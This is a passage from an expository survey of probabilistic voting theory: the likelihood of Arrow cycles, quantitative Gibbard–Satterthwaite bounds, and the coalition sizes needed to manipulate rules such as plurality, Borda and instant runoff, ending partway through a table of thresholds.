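In Arrow's original setting, a rule returns a collective preference for each pair of alternatives. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), this preference depends only on how each voter ranks those two alternatives. A rule that satisfies IIA can still fail by producing a cycle.

With three alternatives A, B and C, such a rule consists of three separate yes-or-no votes. Let xᵢ be +1 if voter i prefers A to B and −1 otherwise. Define yᵢ in the same way for B against C, and zᵢ for C against A. The six rankings correspond to the six sign patterns other than (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). Functions f, g and h turn the lists x, y and z into collective preferences, also written as +1 or −1. The result is a cycle exactly when f(x) = g(y) = h(z).

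For three numbers a, b and c that are each +1 or −1, the expression (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 1 if all three are equal and 0 otherwise. Taking averages gives

Pr[cycle] = ¼ · (1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)]).

Under IC, the average product of any two of xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ is −1/3. Guilbaud's limit depends on the same correlation with a positive sign, 1/3. The sign is negative here because the three comparisons form a cycle.

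To evaluate the averages, Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, used the Fourier expansion, which writes a voting function as a polynomial in the individual votes. For example, the majority of three votes is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

In general, f has one coefficient f̂(T) for each set T of voters, which multiplies the product of the votes in T. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1.

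The noise stability of f at correlation ρ is the average of f(x)f(x′), where x is uniformly random and x′ is a noisy copy of x in which each vote times the original vote averages ρ. For example, if a voting machine misrecords each vote with probability 1 percent, ρ is 0.98. The product of the votes in a set T, multiplied by the same product in the noisy copy, averages ρ^|T|, and the average is zero if the two products are over different sets. The stability is therefore the sum of ρ^|T| · f̂(T)² over all sets T.

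Now suppose the rule is neutral, so one function f decides all three pairs, and reversing every vote reverses its result. Each average in the formula for cycles is then −S, where S is the stability of f at correlation 1/3. Hence

Pr[transitive outcome] = 3/4 + (3/4) · S.

| How the rule decides each pair | S | Transitive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1/3 | 100% |
| Majority of three voters | 7/27 | 94.4% |
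| Majority, large electorate | 0.216 | 91.2% |
| Majority of district majorities, many large districts | 0.139 | 85.4% |
| Product of all votes, large odd electorate | near 0 | 75% |

The second row matches the cycle probability of 1/18 found by enumeration, and the third matches Guilbaud's limit. The district figure follows from a formula in Mossel's *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) for √n districts of √n voters each. Adding a tier of districts raises the probability of a cycle from 8.8 to 14.6 percent.

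The formula also yields a short proof of Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. Because reversing all votes reverses f, only sets with an odd number of voters have nonzero coefficients. Let w be the sum of the squared coefficients of single votes. The stability multiplies this part by 1/3 and the rest by at most 1/27, so

Pr[cycle] ≥ (2/9) · (1 − w).

A rule that never cycles therefore has w = 1, and f is a weighted sum of single votes. Changing one vote changes this sum by twice the size of that vote's coefficient. Since f takes only the values +1 and −1, every coefficient must be 0, +1 or −1. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so only one is nonzero. The rule therefore always follows one voter or always does the opposite of what that voter wants.

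The argument also holds approximately. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that if w is at least 1 − ε, then f differs from such a one-voter rule on a share of possible inputs of order at most ε. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) explains that a neutral rule that cycles with probability δ therefore differs from a dictator or a reversed dictator on a share of inputs of order at most δ.

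The exact minimum is known for rules that give every voter little influence. A voter's influence is the probability that their vote decides the result when all votes are random. It is 1 for a dictator and of order n^(−1/2) for each voter under majority rule. By the "majority is stablest" theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, if every voter's influence is small, S can exceed its limit under majority rule by only a small amount. Under IC, a neutral rule with IIA therefore cycles at least about 8.8 percent of the time unless at least one voter has noticeable influence.

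With more than three alternatives, majority rule still comes close to maximizing the probability of a Condorcet winner among such rules. Mossel notes that very little is known about which rule most often produces a full ranking without cycles. Under majority rule in a large electorate, the probability of such a ranking of m alternatives is exp(−Θ(m^(5/3))). This is far smaller than the estimate of roughly 1/m! that comes from repeatedly finding and removing a Condorcet winner and treating each search as independent.

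### Arrow's theorem for rules that almost never cycle

Without neutrality, a rule can avoid cycles in other ways. For instance, it can always put A on top and use any procedure to choose between B and C. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel 2009) lists all rules that satisfy IIA and never cycle. Each divides the alternatives into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order. A dictator or reversed dictator orders each block of three or more, and any function of the votes can order a block of two.

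Mossel proved that any rule with IIA that rarely cycles is close to a rule on the list. The distance between two rules is the probability under IC that their outcomes differ. For every ε there is a δ, independent of the number of voters, such that any rule with IIA that cycles with probability below δ is within distance m²ε of a rule on the list.

The proof splits into cases according to which voters influence which pairs. In the first case, voter 1 has influence above η on the choice between A and B, meaning that their vote is decisive with probability above η, and voter 2 has influence above η on the choice between B and C. Whether each voter is decisive depends on a different list of pairwise preferences, and the correlation between the two lists is only −1/3. Reverse hypercontractivity then implies that both voters are decisive at once with probability at least η³. When the other ballots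 are fixed at such a profile, Arrow's theorem applies to the remaining two voters, so at least one of their 36 combinations of rankings gives a cycle. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least η³/36. If no voter has much influence on more than one pair, the proof uses a normal approximation. If one voter dominates, it treats that voter's six rankings separately.

Mossel's value of δ is exp(−C/ε²¹), with an unspecified constant C. Even if we set C to 1, for ε = 0.1 this is lower than 6⁻ⁿ until the electorate exceeds 5 × 10²⁰ voters. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved it to

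δ = C · (ε/m²)³,

where the distance is now at most ε. The constant is still extremely small, because Keller uses Mossel's theorem for rules that are not close to the list. The cubic dependence on ε, however, is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

A rule with two supermajority requirements shows where the cube comes from. It always ranks A above B. By default it ranks C above B and A above C, which gives the order ACB. It reverses each default only if the votes against it reach a threshold, set so that each reversal has probability ε. A cycle requires both reversals. Voters who prefer B to C tend not to prefer C to A, so both reversals occur with probability about ε³, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 1 percent and a large electorate, the probability of a cycle is about three in a million, although the rule is 1 percent away from the nearest rule that never cycles.

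Mossel reports an extension to any model in which all voters draw independently from one distribution that gives every ranking positive probability. The extension measures the distance between voting rules under that same distribution. In Perturbed Culture with reference ranking ABC, majority rule almost always returns ABC, so it is close to the constant rule that always returns ABC. This is why majority cycles can become exponentially rare there even though majority rule has no dictator. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for electorates that lean clearly towards one ranking.

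Noam Nisan showed that insisting on transitivity and giving up some IIA instead doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a rule always returns a ranking. Suppose also that, for every pair of alternatives A and B, it orders them differently with probability at most η at two random profiles in which each voter's preference between A and B is the same. A new rule can decide between A and B the way the original most often does, given the voters' preferences between them. The new rule satisfies IIA exactly and differs from the original with probability at most m²η/2. Because the original never cycles, the new rule cycles with at most that probability. If η is small enough, the quantitative Arrow theorem implies that the new rule is close to the list, so the original must be as well.

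Flanigan and colleagues left open whether a rule can satisfy IIA, unanimity and local non-dictatorship with high probability after noise. Reversed dictators give a trivial answer, even if the rule must also be neutral. The rule that elects voter 1's last choice is neutral and always satisfies IIA for single winners. It also always satisfies local non-dictatorship, because voter 1 never gets their first choice. With two or more voters, it violates unanimity only if all of them rank the same alternative first, which noise makes exponentially unlikely.

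### How rare can manipulation be?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs a similar list of exceptions before it can give a probability of manipulation. A rule that differs from a dictatorship at only one profile is not a dictatorship, but voters can manipulate it at very few profiles. The quantitative versions therefore assume that a rule is ε-far from every rule that is immune to manipulation, meaning that turning it into an immune rule would require changing the winner on at least a share ε of all profiles. The immune rules are those that elect one voter's favourite from a fixed set of alternatives, and those that have only two possible winners and under which gaining support never makes an alternative lose.

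Common voting rules are far from all the immune rules. With three alternatives and a large IC electorate, plurality elects any given voter's first choice only about a third of the time, and each alternative wins about a third of the time, so plurality's distance from the nearest immune rule is about 1/3.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) started this line of work in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* and conjectured a bound for more than three alternatives that shrinks only polynomially. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) built on an earlier version of the three-alternative result to prove such a bound for neutral rules in *The Geometry of Manipulation*. Mossel and Rácz (2011) then removed the neutrality condition in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. All three papers assume IC.

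| Result | Rules covered | Lower bound on the probability that some voter can manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three alternatives | Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n if neutral |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more alternatives, neutral | ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz, simpler bound | Three or more alternatives | ε⁵ / (4 n⁷ m¹² (m!)⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz, general bound | Three or more alternatives | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) |

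In the last row, ε is a rule's distance from the set of immune rules. In the other rows, it is the distance from a slightly larger set, which includes every rule that depends on a single voter or has at most two possible winners.

The general bound gives the best guarantee as the number of alternatives grows, but it is tiny. For three alternatives, 1,000 voters and ε = 1/3, it is about 10⁻³²⁶, while the simpler bound is about 10⁻³³. Below about 380 voters, the general bound is lower than the 6⁻ⁿ that follows from the classical theorem. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimize them. Some decline with n is unavoidable, because a single voter can manipulate plurality only near a tie, which has probability of order n^(−1/2).

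Friedgut and colleagues prove their result by reducing it to Arrow's theorem. Fix how every voter orders A and B. Each voter can still put C above both, between them or below both, which gives 3ⁿ profiles. Now let one voter move C down, and suppose that A wins before the move but not after it. Then one of the two ballots is a profitable misreport for a voter whose true ranking is the other:

- If B wins after the move, the voter orders A and B the same way on both ballots and so prefers the same one of the two results either way.
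- If C wins after the move and the lower ballot still puts C above A, a voter with the higher ballot gains by lowering C. If the lower ballot puts A above C, a voter with that ballot gains by raising C.

The same holds if B wins before the move. Without any manipulation, A would therefore keep winning as voters moved C to the bottom, and so would B if it had won at the start. But all profiles with the same preferences between A and B become identical once everyone ranks C last, and only one alternative can win there. So for any fixed preferences between A and B, a rule without manipulation can elect only one of the two, wherever voters put C. A correlation inequality extends this to rules that are rarely manipulable, for which the choice between A and B rarely depends on C.

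The next step is to build a pairwise rule that ranks A above B if, given the voters' preferences between the two, the original rule elects A more often than B. The pairwise rule satisfies IIA and rarely cycles, so by the quantitative Arrow theorem it is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts one alternative at the top or the bottom. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

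For more alternatives, the proofs are geometric. They use a network in which two profiles are connected if they differ in one ballot, and they divide this network into regions by winner. Every manipulation crosses a border between regions. Mossel and Rácz show that, from the same profile, two different voters can often move the result across different borders, such as one from A to B and the other from A to C. With the remaining ballots fixed, the rule for these two voters has three possible winners and no dictator. By the classical Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some combination of their ballots then gives a manipulable profile.

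These bounds were partly a response to a 1989 proposal by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick to deter manipulation by choosing rules under which a profitable misreport is hard to compute. Isaksson and colleagues showed that for neutral rules far from a dictatorship, a manipulation can be found by picking a random voter and shuffling four adjacent alternatives on their ballot. This succeeds with at least inverse polynomial probability, so computational difficulty cannot prevent every manipulation. Friedgut and colleagues caution that these theorems assume uniformly random ballots, and that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently. An inverse polynomial probability is also compatible with nearly all profiles offering no manipulation, as under plurality.

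Dropping neutrality allows rules that restrict which alternatives can win or that favour an alternative when breaking ties. Mossel and Rácz mention a 2010 New York State Senate election in which a dead man was on the ballot and received 828 votes. He could not have taken the seat, so the rule could not treat all candidates alike.

### The price of always electing the Condorcet winner

Much sharper bounds exist for rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) combines this criterion with the group version of one of four other axioms: participation, strategy-proofness, half-way monotonicity, and Maskin monotonicity. Half-way monotonicity requires that no group gains by reversing its ballots. Maskin monotonicity requires that the winner still wins after a group changes its ballots, provided that no alternative moves from below the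 winner to above it on any ballot.

Let k be the largest group allowed, with k at most √n. Whatever the rule, the adversary in the semi-random model can make the probability that it violates the Condorcet criterion or the chosen companion axiom at least

Ω(k/√n).

This result requires at least four alternatives for participation and half-way monotonicity, and at least three for the other two axioms. The set Π must meet the conditions of Xia's theorem on polyhedra, and some average of the distributions in Π must be uniform. Impartial culture (IC) meets these requirements, so the bound also holds under IC, where there is no adversary.

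The argument for strategy-proofness starts from a profile with a narrow majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by at most √n votes. Suppose A wins, and voters with the ranking BCA switch to CBA in groups of k. These voters rank A last, so any change of winner would benefit the group that caused it. If no group can manipulate, A keeps winning. But after about √n/k groups have switched, C beats both A and B, and the Condorcet criterion requires C to win. At least one profile along the way therefore violates one of the two axioms. If B or C wins at the start, a similar chain leads to the same conflict.

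From each starting profile, the three chains form a tree of about 3√n/k profiles, at least one of which is a violation. Many trees could share the same violation, so Xia runs the chains backwards to bound how many trees can contain any one profile. Profiles in this region are in roughly equal numbers of trees, so the share of violations among them is at least of order k/√n.

The last step is to convert this share into a probability. All these profiles have histograms within order √n of an even split among the rankings, and the probability that a random electorate's histogram is in this range doesn't vanish as n grows. Under IC, all profiles are equally probable, so the share converts directly. In the semi-random model, voters may have different distributions, and the rule may treat voters differently. Xia picks distributions whose average is close to uniform and considers all n! ways of assigning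 them to the voters. The average probability of a violation over these assignments is at least of order k/√n, so the probability is at least that high for some assignment.

Participation requires a longer chain, which Xia takes from a proof by Dominik Peters. It begins with ten voters:

- 2 voters: ABDC
- 3 voters: BDCA
- 3 voters: CABD
- 2 voters: DCAB

Suppose a rule satisfies participation and the Condorcet criterion, and A or B wins. If two voters with the ranking ABCD then join one at a time, the winner must still be A or B, because otherwise one of them would have gotten a better result by not voting.

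Suppose A now wins and the three BDCA voters leave. They rank A last, so they would gain by leaving if the winner changed. A must therefore still win, but C now beats each rival by 5 to 4.

If B wins instead, we can remove the two DCAB voters, who rank B last, and then the three CABD voters, who prefer both A and C to B. Participation then allows only B or D to win. But four of the seven remaining voters rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner. If C or D wins at the start, the same argument works after swapping A with D and B with C.

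To apply this to large electorates, Xia multiplies the numbers of voters in each step by √n and adds them to a nearly even split of rankings. Adding or removing ballots would change n, so Xia reverses ballots instead. If a group gains when its ballots are reversed, participation fails at the profile before or after the reversal. To see why, consider who would win if the group abstained. If the group ranks that winner above the original one, it gains by abstaining before the reversal. Otherwise, voters who truly held the reversed ranking would gain by abstaining after it.

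Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze attain the optimal rate for participation by single voters, and for strategy-proofness with groups of any size up to √n. Xia (2023), in the published version of *Semi-random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, adds half-way monotonicity, because if voters can't gain by any misreport, they can't gain by reversing their ballots. A new rule could therefore improve on maximin or Copeland by at most a constant factor in these cases, although that factor might be large when there are many alternatives. Xia conjectures that the remaining bounds are attainable too. By contrast, scoring rules and instant runoff violate at least one of the Condorcet criterion and participation with a probability that stays above a positive constant.

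The bound depends on close elections being reasonably likely. Under Perturbed Culture with a fixed θ above 0, close head-to-head results become exponentially rare, and so do violations by single voters under Copeland's rule. The theorem also does not cover IAC, because its voters are not independent.

Xia argues that a violation rate of 1/√n may still be too high if violations are expensive. Suppose each violation leads to a new vote that costs each of the n voters one unit. The expected total cost is then of order √n, which grows with the electorate. But the expected cost per voter is of order 1/√n. With a million voters, that is on the order of a thousandth of the cost of voting once, which is a weak reason to look for another rule.

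In Xia's other example, every voter complains on social media and loses one unit of utility for each complaint they see. The total loss is n² per violation, and the expected loss per voter grows like √n. This assumes that voters notice the violation and that everyone sees everyone else's complaints. Recognizing a no-show paradox requires the full ballots, because the result has to be compared with that of an election that never took place. The concern is more persuasive for groups. With a million voters, the probability of a violation no longer has to vanish when groups of up to a thousand are considered, whichever rule is in use.

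For rules that don't satisfy the Condorcet criterion, a wide gap remains between the general lower bound of order n⁻⁶⁷ and plurality's n^(−1/2). Xia lists semi-random versions of the Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems as open problems. The method above needs a proof that reaches a contradiction after a fixed number of profiles, but the number of profiles used in the existing proofs of these theorems grows with n.

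## How often voters can gain by misreporting

For rules that don't always elect the Condorcet winner, the general lower bound on the probability of manipulation with n voters is of order n⁻⁶⁷, which is far too low to help in choosing between plurality, Borda and instant runoff. Results about particular rules are much more precise, but interpreting them requires knowing how many voters may misreport together.

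In the nine-voter profile from the first section, plurality elects A with four first places, against three for C and two for B. If ties are broken alphabetically, no single voter can gain by misreporting. If one BCA voter ranks C first, A and C tie and A still wins. If both do, C wins by 5 to 4, and both prefer C to A. With 1,000 copies of the profile, A leads C by 1,000 votes, so electing C takes 1,001 of the BCA voters. Neither one voter nor a coalition of 500 can then gain by misreporting, but a coalition of unlimited size can.

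A claim that a rule is "rarely manipulable" may concern one voter, a coalition of at most B voters, or a coalition of any size. In the same model, the probability of manipulation can be close to 0 for a single voter and close to 1 for coalitions of any size.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by changing their ballots, whether or not they would want to. In the nine-voter profile it is 1, because a single ABC voter could make C win by ranking C first. This isn't a manipulation, because C is that voter's last choice. The margin of victory is never larger than the size of the smallest manipulating coalition, so if few profiles have a margin of victory of k or less, few are open to manipulation by k voters.

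### Coalitions of limited size

In the 1970s, Pazner and Wesley proved that under IC and plurality, the probability that a single voter can gain by misreporting tends to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. They noted that the same is true of coalitions of n^α voters if α is below 1/2. Peleg extended the result to all scoring rules, to coalitions that grow more slowly than √n, and to voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, provided it makes every ranking possible. Nitzan showed that the probability falls in large electorates under Borda and plurality. Slinko showed that for a single voter it is at most of order 1/√n under many rules and exactly of that order under plurality. Baharad and Neeman obtained the same upper bound for scoring rules and Copeland when voters' preferences have small local correlations.

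Xia reviews this work in *The Impact of a Coalition* and determines the rate for coalitions of every size. Under IC, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can gain is

Θ(min(B/√n, 1))

for scoring rules with whole-number points, instant runoff, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin and Copeland. The number of alternatives is fixed, and n must be large enough. The probability that the margin of victory is at most B has the same rate. In the semi-random model, this is also the rate of the highest probability that the adversary can bring about, provided that some average of the available distributions is uniform. No hyperplane rule has a higher rate in that model, whatever the adversary's distributions, as long as they meet the usual conditions.

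The formula gives the chance that a random profile lands within about B votes of a boundary between two winners. As in the earlier argument about small groups, the profiles that B voters can push across the boundary form a slab whose thickness is of order B, while the histogram spreads over about √n. Once B reaches √n, the slab is as thick as that spread, and the probability stops growing roughly in proportion to B.

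For plurality with three alternatives and 10,000 voters, the normal approximation gives these figures:

| Largest coalition allowed | Probability that some coalition can gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 14% |
| 50 | about 60% |
| 100 | about 89% |
| 200 | over 99% |

At first, each additional manipulator adds about 1.5 percentage points. With a million voters, each adds only about 0.15.

Xia derives the rate from an extension of the theorem on polyhedra. Let d₀ be the dimension of the cone of histograms on the boundary between the old winner and the new one, and let d∞ be the dimension of the cone of histograms from which an unlimited coalition could bring about the change. If the expected histogram lies on the boundary, the probability for B between 1 and √n is of order

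B^(d∞ − d₀) / n^((m! − d₀)/2).

An ordinary manipulation has to overcome one gap, between the winner and the runner-up. In that case d∞ = m! and d₀ = m! − 1, which gives B/√n.

A coalition that wants to elect the alternative with the lowest score has a harder task, because that alternative must overtake all the others. All m scores must therefore be close together. This requires m − 1 small gaps, so d₀ = m! − (m − 1). Xia proves that the probability is

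Θ(min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1))

for every scoring rule except veto, if B and n are large enough. With four alternatives, a million voters and a coalition of ten, this is about one in a million up to a constant factor, compared with one in a hundred for an ordinary manipulation. Doubling the coalition multiplies the probability by eight. Under veto it is always zero. Voters who prefer the last-placed alternative to the winner don't rank it last in the first place, so they cannot reduce its number of last places.

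All these small probabilities assume that nothing shifts many ballots at once. Xia also considers contaminated data, where a second adversary sees the randomly drawn ballots and changes up to a share ψ of them. For any fixed ψ above 0, the adversary can keep the probability of manipulation at or above a positive constant, even for a single voter. Under plurality with three alternatives and a million IC voters, the winner leads by about 490 votes on average. An adversary who can change 1 percent of the ballots can alter 10,000, more than enough to create a near-tie. This is a worst case, since real errors and campaigns don't aim for near-ties, but it shows how much the 1/√n rate depends on voters being independent.

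### How many manipulators different rules require

In 2026, Durand pointed out that the rate B/√n cannot be used to compare rules because so many share it. The constant factors differ, though, and Pritchard and Wilson calculated them for scoring rules under IC in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*.

Under plurality, the smallest coalition that can gain is about as large as the winner's lead in votes. Under Borda with m alternatives, the voters who can help most are those who rank the runner-up directly above the winner. Each of them can close the gap by m − 2 points by moving the runner-up to the top and the winner to the bottom. They must also vary where they put the other alternatives, so that none of them overtakes the runner-up. The coalition therefore needs about as many members as the winner's lead in points divided by m − 2.

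In a large electorate, the size of the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result, divided by √n, is distributed approximately as a constant times the gap between the two largest of m independent standard normal variables. A larger constant means manipulation takes more voters. The last column of the table covers the rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two alternatives.

| Alternatives | Plurality | Borda | Top two |
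|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | (same as veto) |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

With three alternatives, manipulating Borda takes about 1.7 times as many voters as manipulating plurality. Borda's advantage shrinks quickly as alternatives are added, and with five or more, some other scoring rule is harder to manipulate than Borda for coalitions of every size. Plurality is always easier to manipulate than Borda by this measure.

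Under veto, the constant is the same as under plurality if the runner-up has fewer last places than the average alternative. Otherwise no coalition can succeed, however large. Voters who prefer the runner-up to the winner never rank the runner-up last, so they cannot reduce its number of last places by misreporting. The total number of last places is fixed, so if the runner-up's number is above average, the other alternatives cannot all exceed it. With three alternatives, this protects half of all profiles in a large IC electorate, but with six or more it protects few.

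### Coalitions chosen in advance

The probabilities so far concern whether some coalition exists, and its members can be identified after the ballots are known. A group fixed beforehand, such as the members of a union, has less power. In the earlier example of a million voters tossing fair coins, a thousand voters could overturn the result about 95 percent of the time, but only if all thousand came from the winning side. A thousand voters chosen beforehand would split about evenly, so they could overturn a margin of only up to about 1,000 votes, which occurs about 68 percent of the time.

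According to Mossel and colleagues, Procaccia and Rosenschein first showed for scoring rules that the power of a group of misreporting voters changes when its size is about √n, where n is the number of voters. In a large electorate, a group that grows more slowly than √n can almost never change the result, while one that grows faster can almost always elect any alternative it likes, even if its share of the electorate shrinks to zero. Xia and Conitzer extended this result to hyperplane rules.

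Mossel and colleagues studied groups of c√n voters out of n, where c is a constant. They assumed that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, that every ranking is possible, and that every alternative has a fixed positive chance of winning. For every hyperplane rule and each c, the probability that the group can change the outcome then approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 as n grows, and this limit varies smoothly with c. The same is true of the probability that the group can elect any alternative it likes, and of both probabilities when the group can be chosen after the vote. This last case includes the margin of victory, which matters for audits that check whether a counting error could have changed the winner.

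They also proved that a group of c√n voters has near-total power under any rule that treats voters alike, hyperplane rule or not, if c is large enough. Their explicit value of c is very conservative. It is about 386 for a guaranteed 90 percent chance with three alternatives under IC and a rule that treats the alternatives alike. With fewer than about 149,000 voters, a group of 386√n would be larger than the whole electorate.

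These results cover only whether voters can change the winner, not whether they would want to. The thousand voters in the coin example can often change the winner, but those who already support the winner have no reason to help.

### Coalitions of any size

If a coalition can be any size, it can manipulate plurality whenever the voters who prefer some rival to the winner outnumber those who rank the winner first, because they can all vote for the rival. In the nine-voter profile, A wins with four first-place votes, but five voters prefer C to A and can elect C by all voting for C.

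For three alternatives, such conditions define polytopes whose volumes give the exact limits under IAC. Lepelley and Mbih calculated the limits for plurality and veto by hand. Favardin, Lepelley and Serais characterized the manipulable profiles for Borda in 2002, but its exact limit took longer because the full quasi-polynomial may have a period as long as 2,520. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, avoided the full quasi-polynomial by calculating only the volume, which gives a limit of 132953/264600. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2019), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, derived the conditions for any number of alternatives and estimated the volumes for four and five alternatives by random sampling.

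| Manipulable share under IAC, large electorate | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7/24 ≈ 29.2% | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Borda | 50.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Veto | 14/27 ≈ 51.9% | 87.1% | 97.2% |

Of the three rules, veto is the most manipulable with three alternatives and the least manipulable with five. Most of the exact results are for three alternatives, so the rankings of rules they provide may not hold when there are more.

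The rise is steep because IAC spreads the voters over m! rankings, and as m! grows, the share of voters in any large group of rankings varies less. With three alternatives, an alternative's share of first places has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so a winner can be far ahead. With five, the standard deviation is below 4 points, so the winner has little more than a fifth of the first places, while about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner.

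Under IC, in a large electorate, each of m alternatives gets close to 1/m of the first places, and close to half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. With three or more alternatives, those voters almost always outnumber the winner's supporters and can elect the rival by all voting for it, so plurality is almost always manipulable. Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that the probability of manipulability tends to 1 for many rules, including maximin. Pritchard and Wilson confirm this for every scoring rule except veto. Instant runoff seems to be another exception. Lepelley and Valognes proved that its limit lies strictly between 0 and 1 for three alternatives, and simulations suggest the same for more.

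Under IC, most rules score 100 percent because no alternative has a real lead, so the measure gives no basis for choosing among those rules. Comparing the rules requires a model in which one alternative can be stronger than the others.

### A threshold for plurality

Perturbed Culture, where voters take the reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draw at random, is probably the simplest such model. Let A be the first alternative in the reference ranking. In a large electorate, A's share of first places is close to θ + (1 − θ)/m. Only voters who drew at random can prefer a given rival B to A, and half of them do. Plurality is therefore manipulable if

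(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which simplifies to

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

In 2025, Durand proved that the probability of manipulation tends to 1 below this threshold and to 0 above it. With four alternatives, the threshold is 0.2, where 40 percent of voters rank A first and 20 percent rank each rival first. For each rival, 40 percent of voters prefer that rival to A.

Below the threshold, A still leads each rival by about θn votes, so the coalition must be larger than θn. With four alternatives, 10,000 voters and θ = 0.1, the coalition needs about 1,000 voters, ten times √n. Single voters and small groups therefore almost never succeed, although coalitions of unlimited size almost always do.

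The probability of manipulation converges exponentially fast as the number of voters grows, but the rate is slow near the threshold. With four alternatives and θ = 0.25, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about one in a hundred million for 10,000 voters, but 43 percent for 1,000 voters. In Durand's simulations exactly at the threshold, the probability approaches a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of alternatives.

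### Why runoffs are harder to manipulate

Plurality with runoff has a lower threshold because a coalition must keep A out of the final. If A reaches the final, it beats the coalition's favourite, B, because a majority prefers A to B and the coalition cannot change that. The coalition therefore has to lift both B and a third alternative, D, above A in the first round.

B receives first places only from the coalition, because voters who prefer A to B don't rank B first. D already has a share of (1 − θ)/(2m) from voters outside the coalition. The coalition, with a share of (1 − θ)/2, must supply the rest:

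(1 − θ)/2 > 2·(θ + (1 − θ)/m) − (1 − θ)/(2m).

This simplifies to θ < (m − 3)/(5m − 3). The threshold is 0 for three alternatives and 1/17, or about 0.06, for four.

Such a manipulation also takes more coordination than under plurality, where all coalition members can cast the same ballot. In the strategy from Durand's proof, with five alternatives and θ = 0.05, about 63 percent of the coalition rank B first and 37 percent rank D first. If too many rank B first, D misses the final and A wins.

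For instant runoff, the threshold is 0 for any number of alternatives. Durand explains this using the Super Condorcet Winner. An alternative is a Super Condorcet Winner if, in every set of k alternatives that includes it, more than 1/k of the voters prefer it to all the others. For sets of two, this is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner. In the nine-voter profile, B is the Condorcet winner but not a Super Condorcet Winner, because only two of the nine voters rank it first among all three alternatives.

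A Super Condorcet Winner A always wins under instant runoff, and no coalition can prevent it:

1. Suppose that a coalition wants to elect B. All its members prefer B to A.
2. As long as B remains in the count, none of their true rankings contributes to A's first places, so misreporting cannot take any away.
3. A therefore keeps more than 1/k of the first places in every round with k alternatives, which is more than the average, so the rule never eliminates it while B remains.
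4. B can only win if A drops out first, which is impossible.

Under Perturbed Culture, A's expected share in every set of k alternatives is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which exceeds 1/k for any θ above 0. A large enough electorate therefore almost always has a Super Condorcet Winner, which makes instant runoff immune to misreporting. The sampling error in A's share is of order 1/√n, so the number of voters, n, must be well above 1/θ². If θ is 0.01, for example, 10,000 voters are still too few.

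### Families of rules with the same threshold

In the 2026 paper, Durand calculated thresholds for the other standard rules based on rankings. Many of these thresholds are the same, for reasons the maximin rule illustrates. Suppose A wins and a coalition prefers B. The coalition cannot increase B's support against A, since its members already rank B above A. It can only reduce A's support against some other alternative D by ranking D above A. But every voter who prefers A to both B and D is outside the coalition and still ranks A above D. The coalition fails if, for every choice of B and D, more voters prefer A to both of them than prefer B to A.

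Durand calls an alternative that meets this condition a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner. In Perturbed Culture, a third of the voters who draw at random prefer A to two given rivals, so the condition is

θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2,

or θ > 1/7. The same threshold applies to ranked pairs, Schulze, and Young's rule, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner.

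If, for every two other alternatives B and D, more than half of all voters prefer A to both, then no coalition can stop A from being the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots. A therefore wins under every Condorcet extension, meaning every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The condition is θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4, so no Condorcet extension has a threshold above 1/4. The threshold is exactly 1/4 for Black's rule, Copeland's rule, and Slater's rule, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority preferences and elects its top alternative.

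A third condition lies between these two. It adds up A's support over sets of rivals, as Borda scores do, and gives the threshold (m − 2)/(4m − 5). This threshold applies to Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly drops the alternative with the lowest Borda score, and to Nanson's rule, which drops all alternatives below the average Borda score. It also applies to Kemeny–Young and Dodgson, although neither rule eliminates alternatives.

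| Rules | Threshold | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
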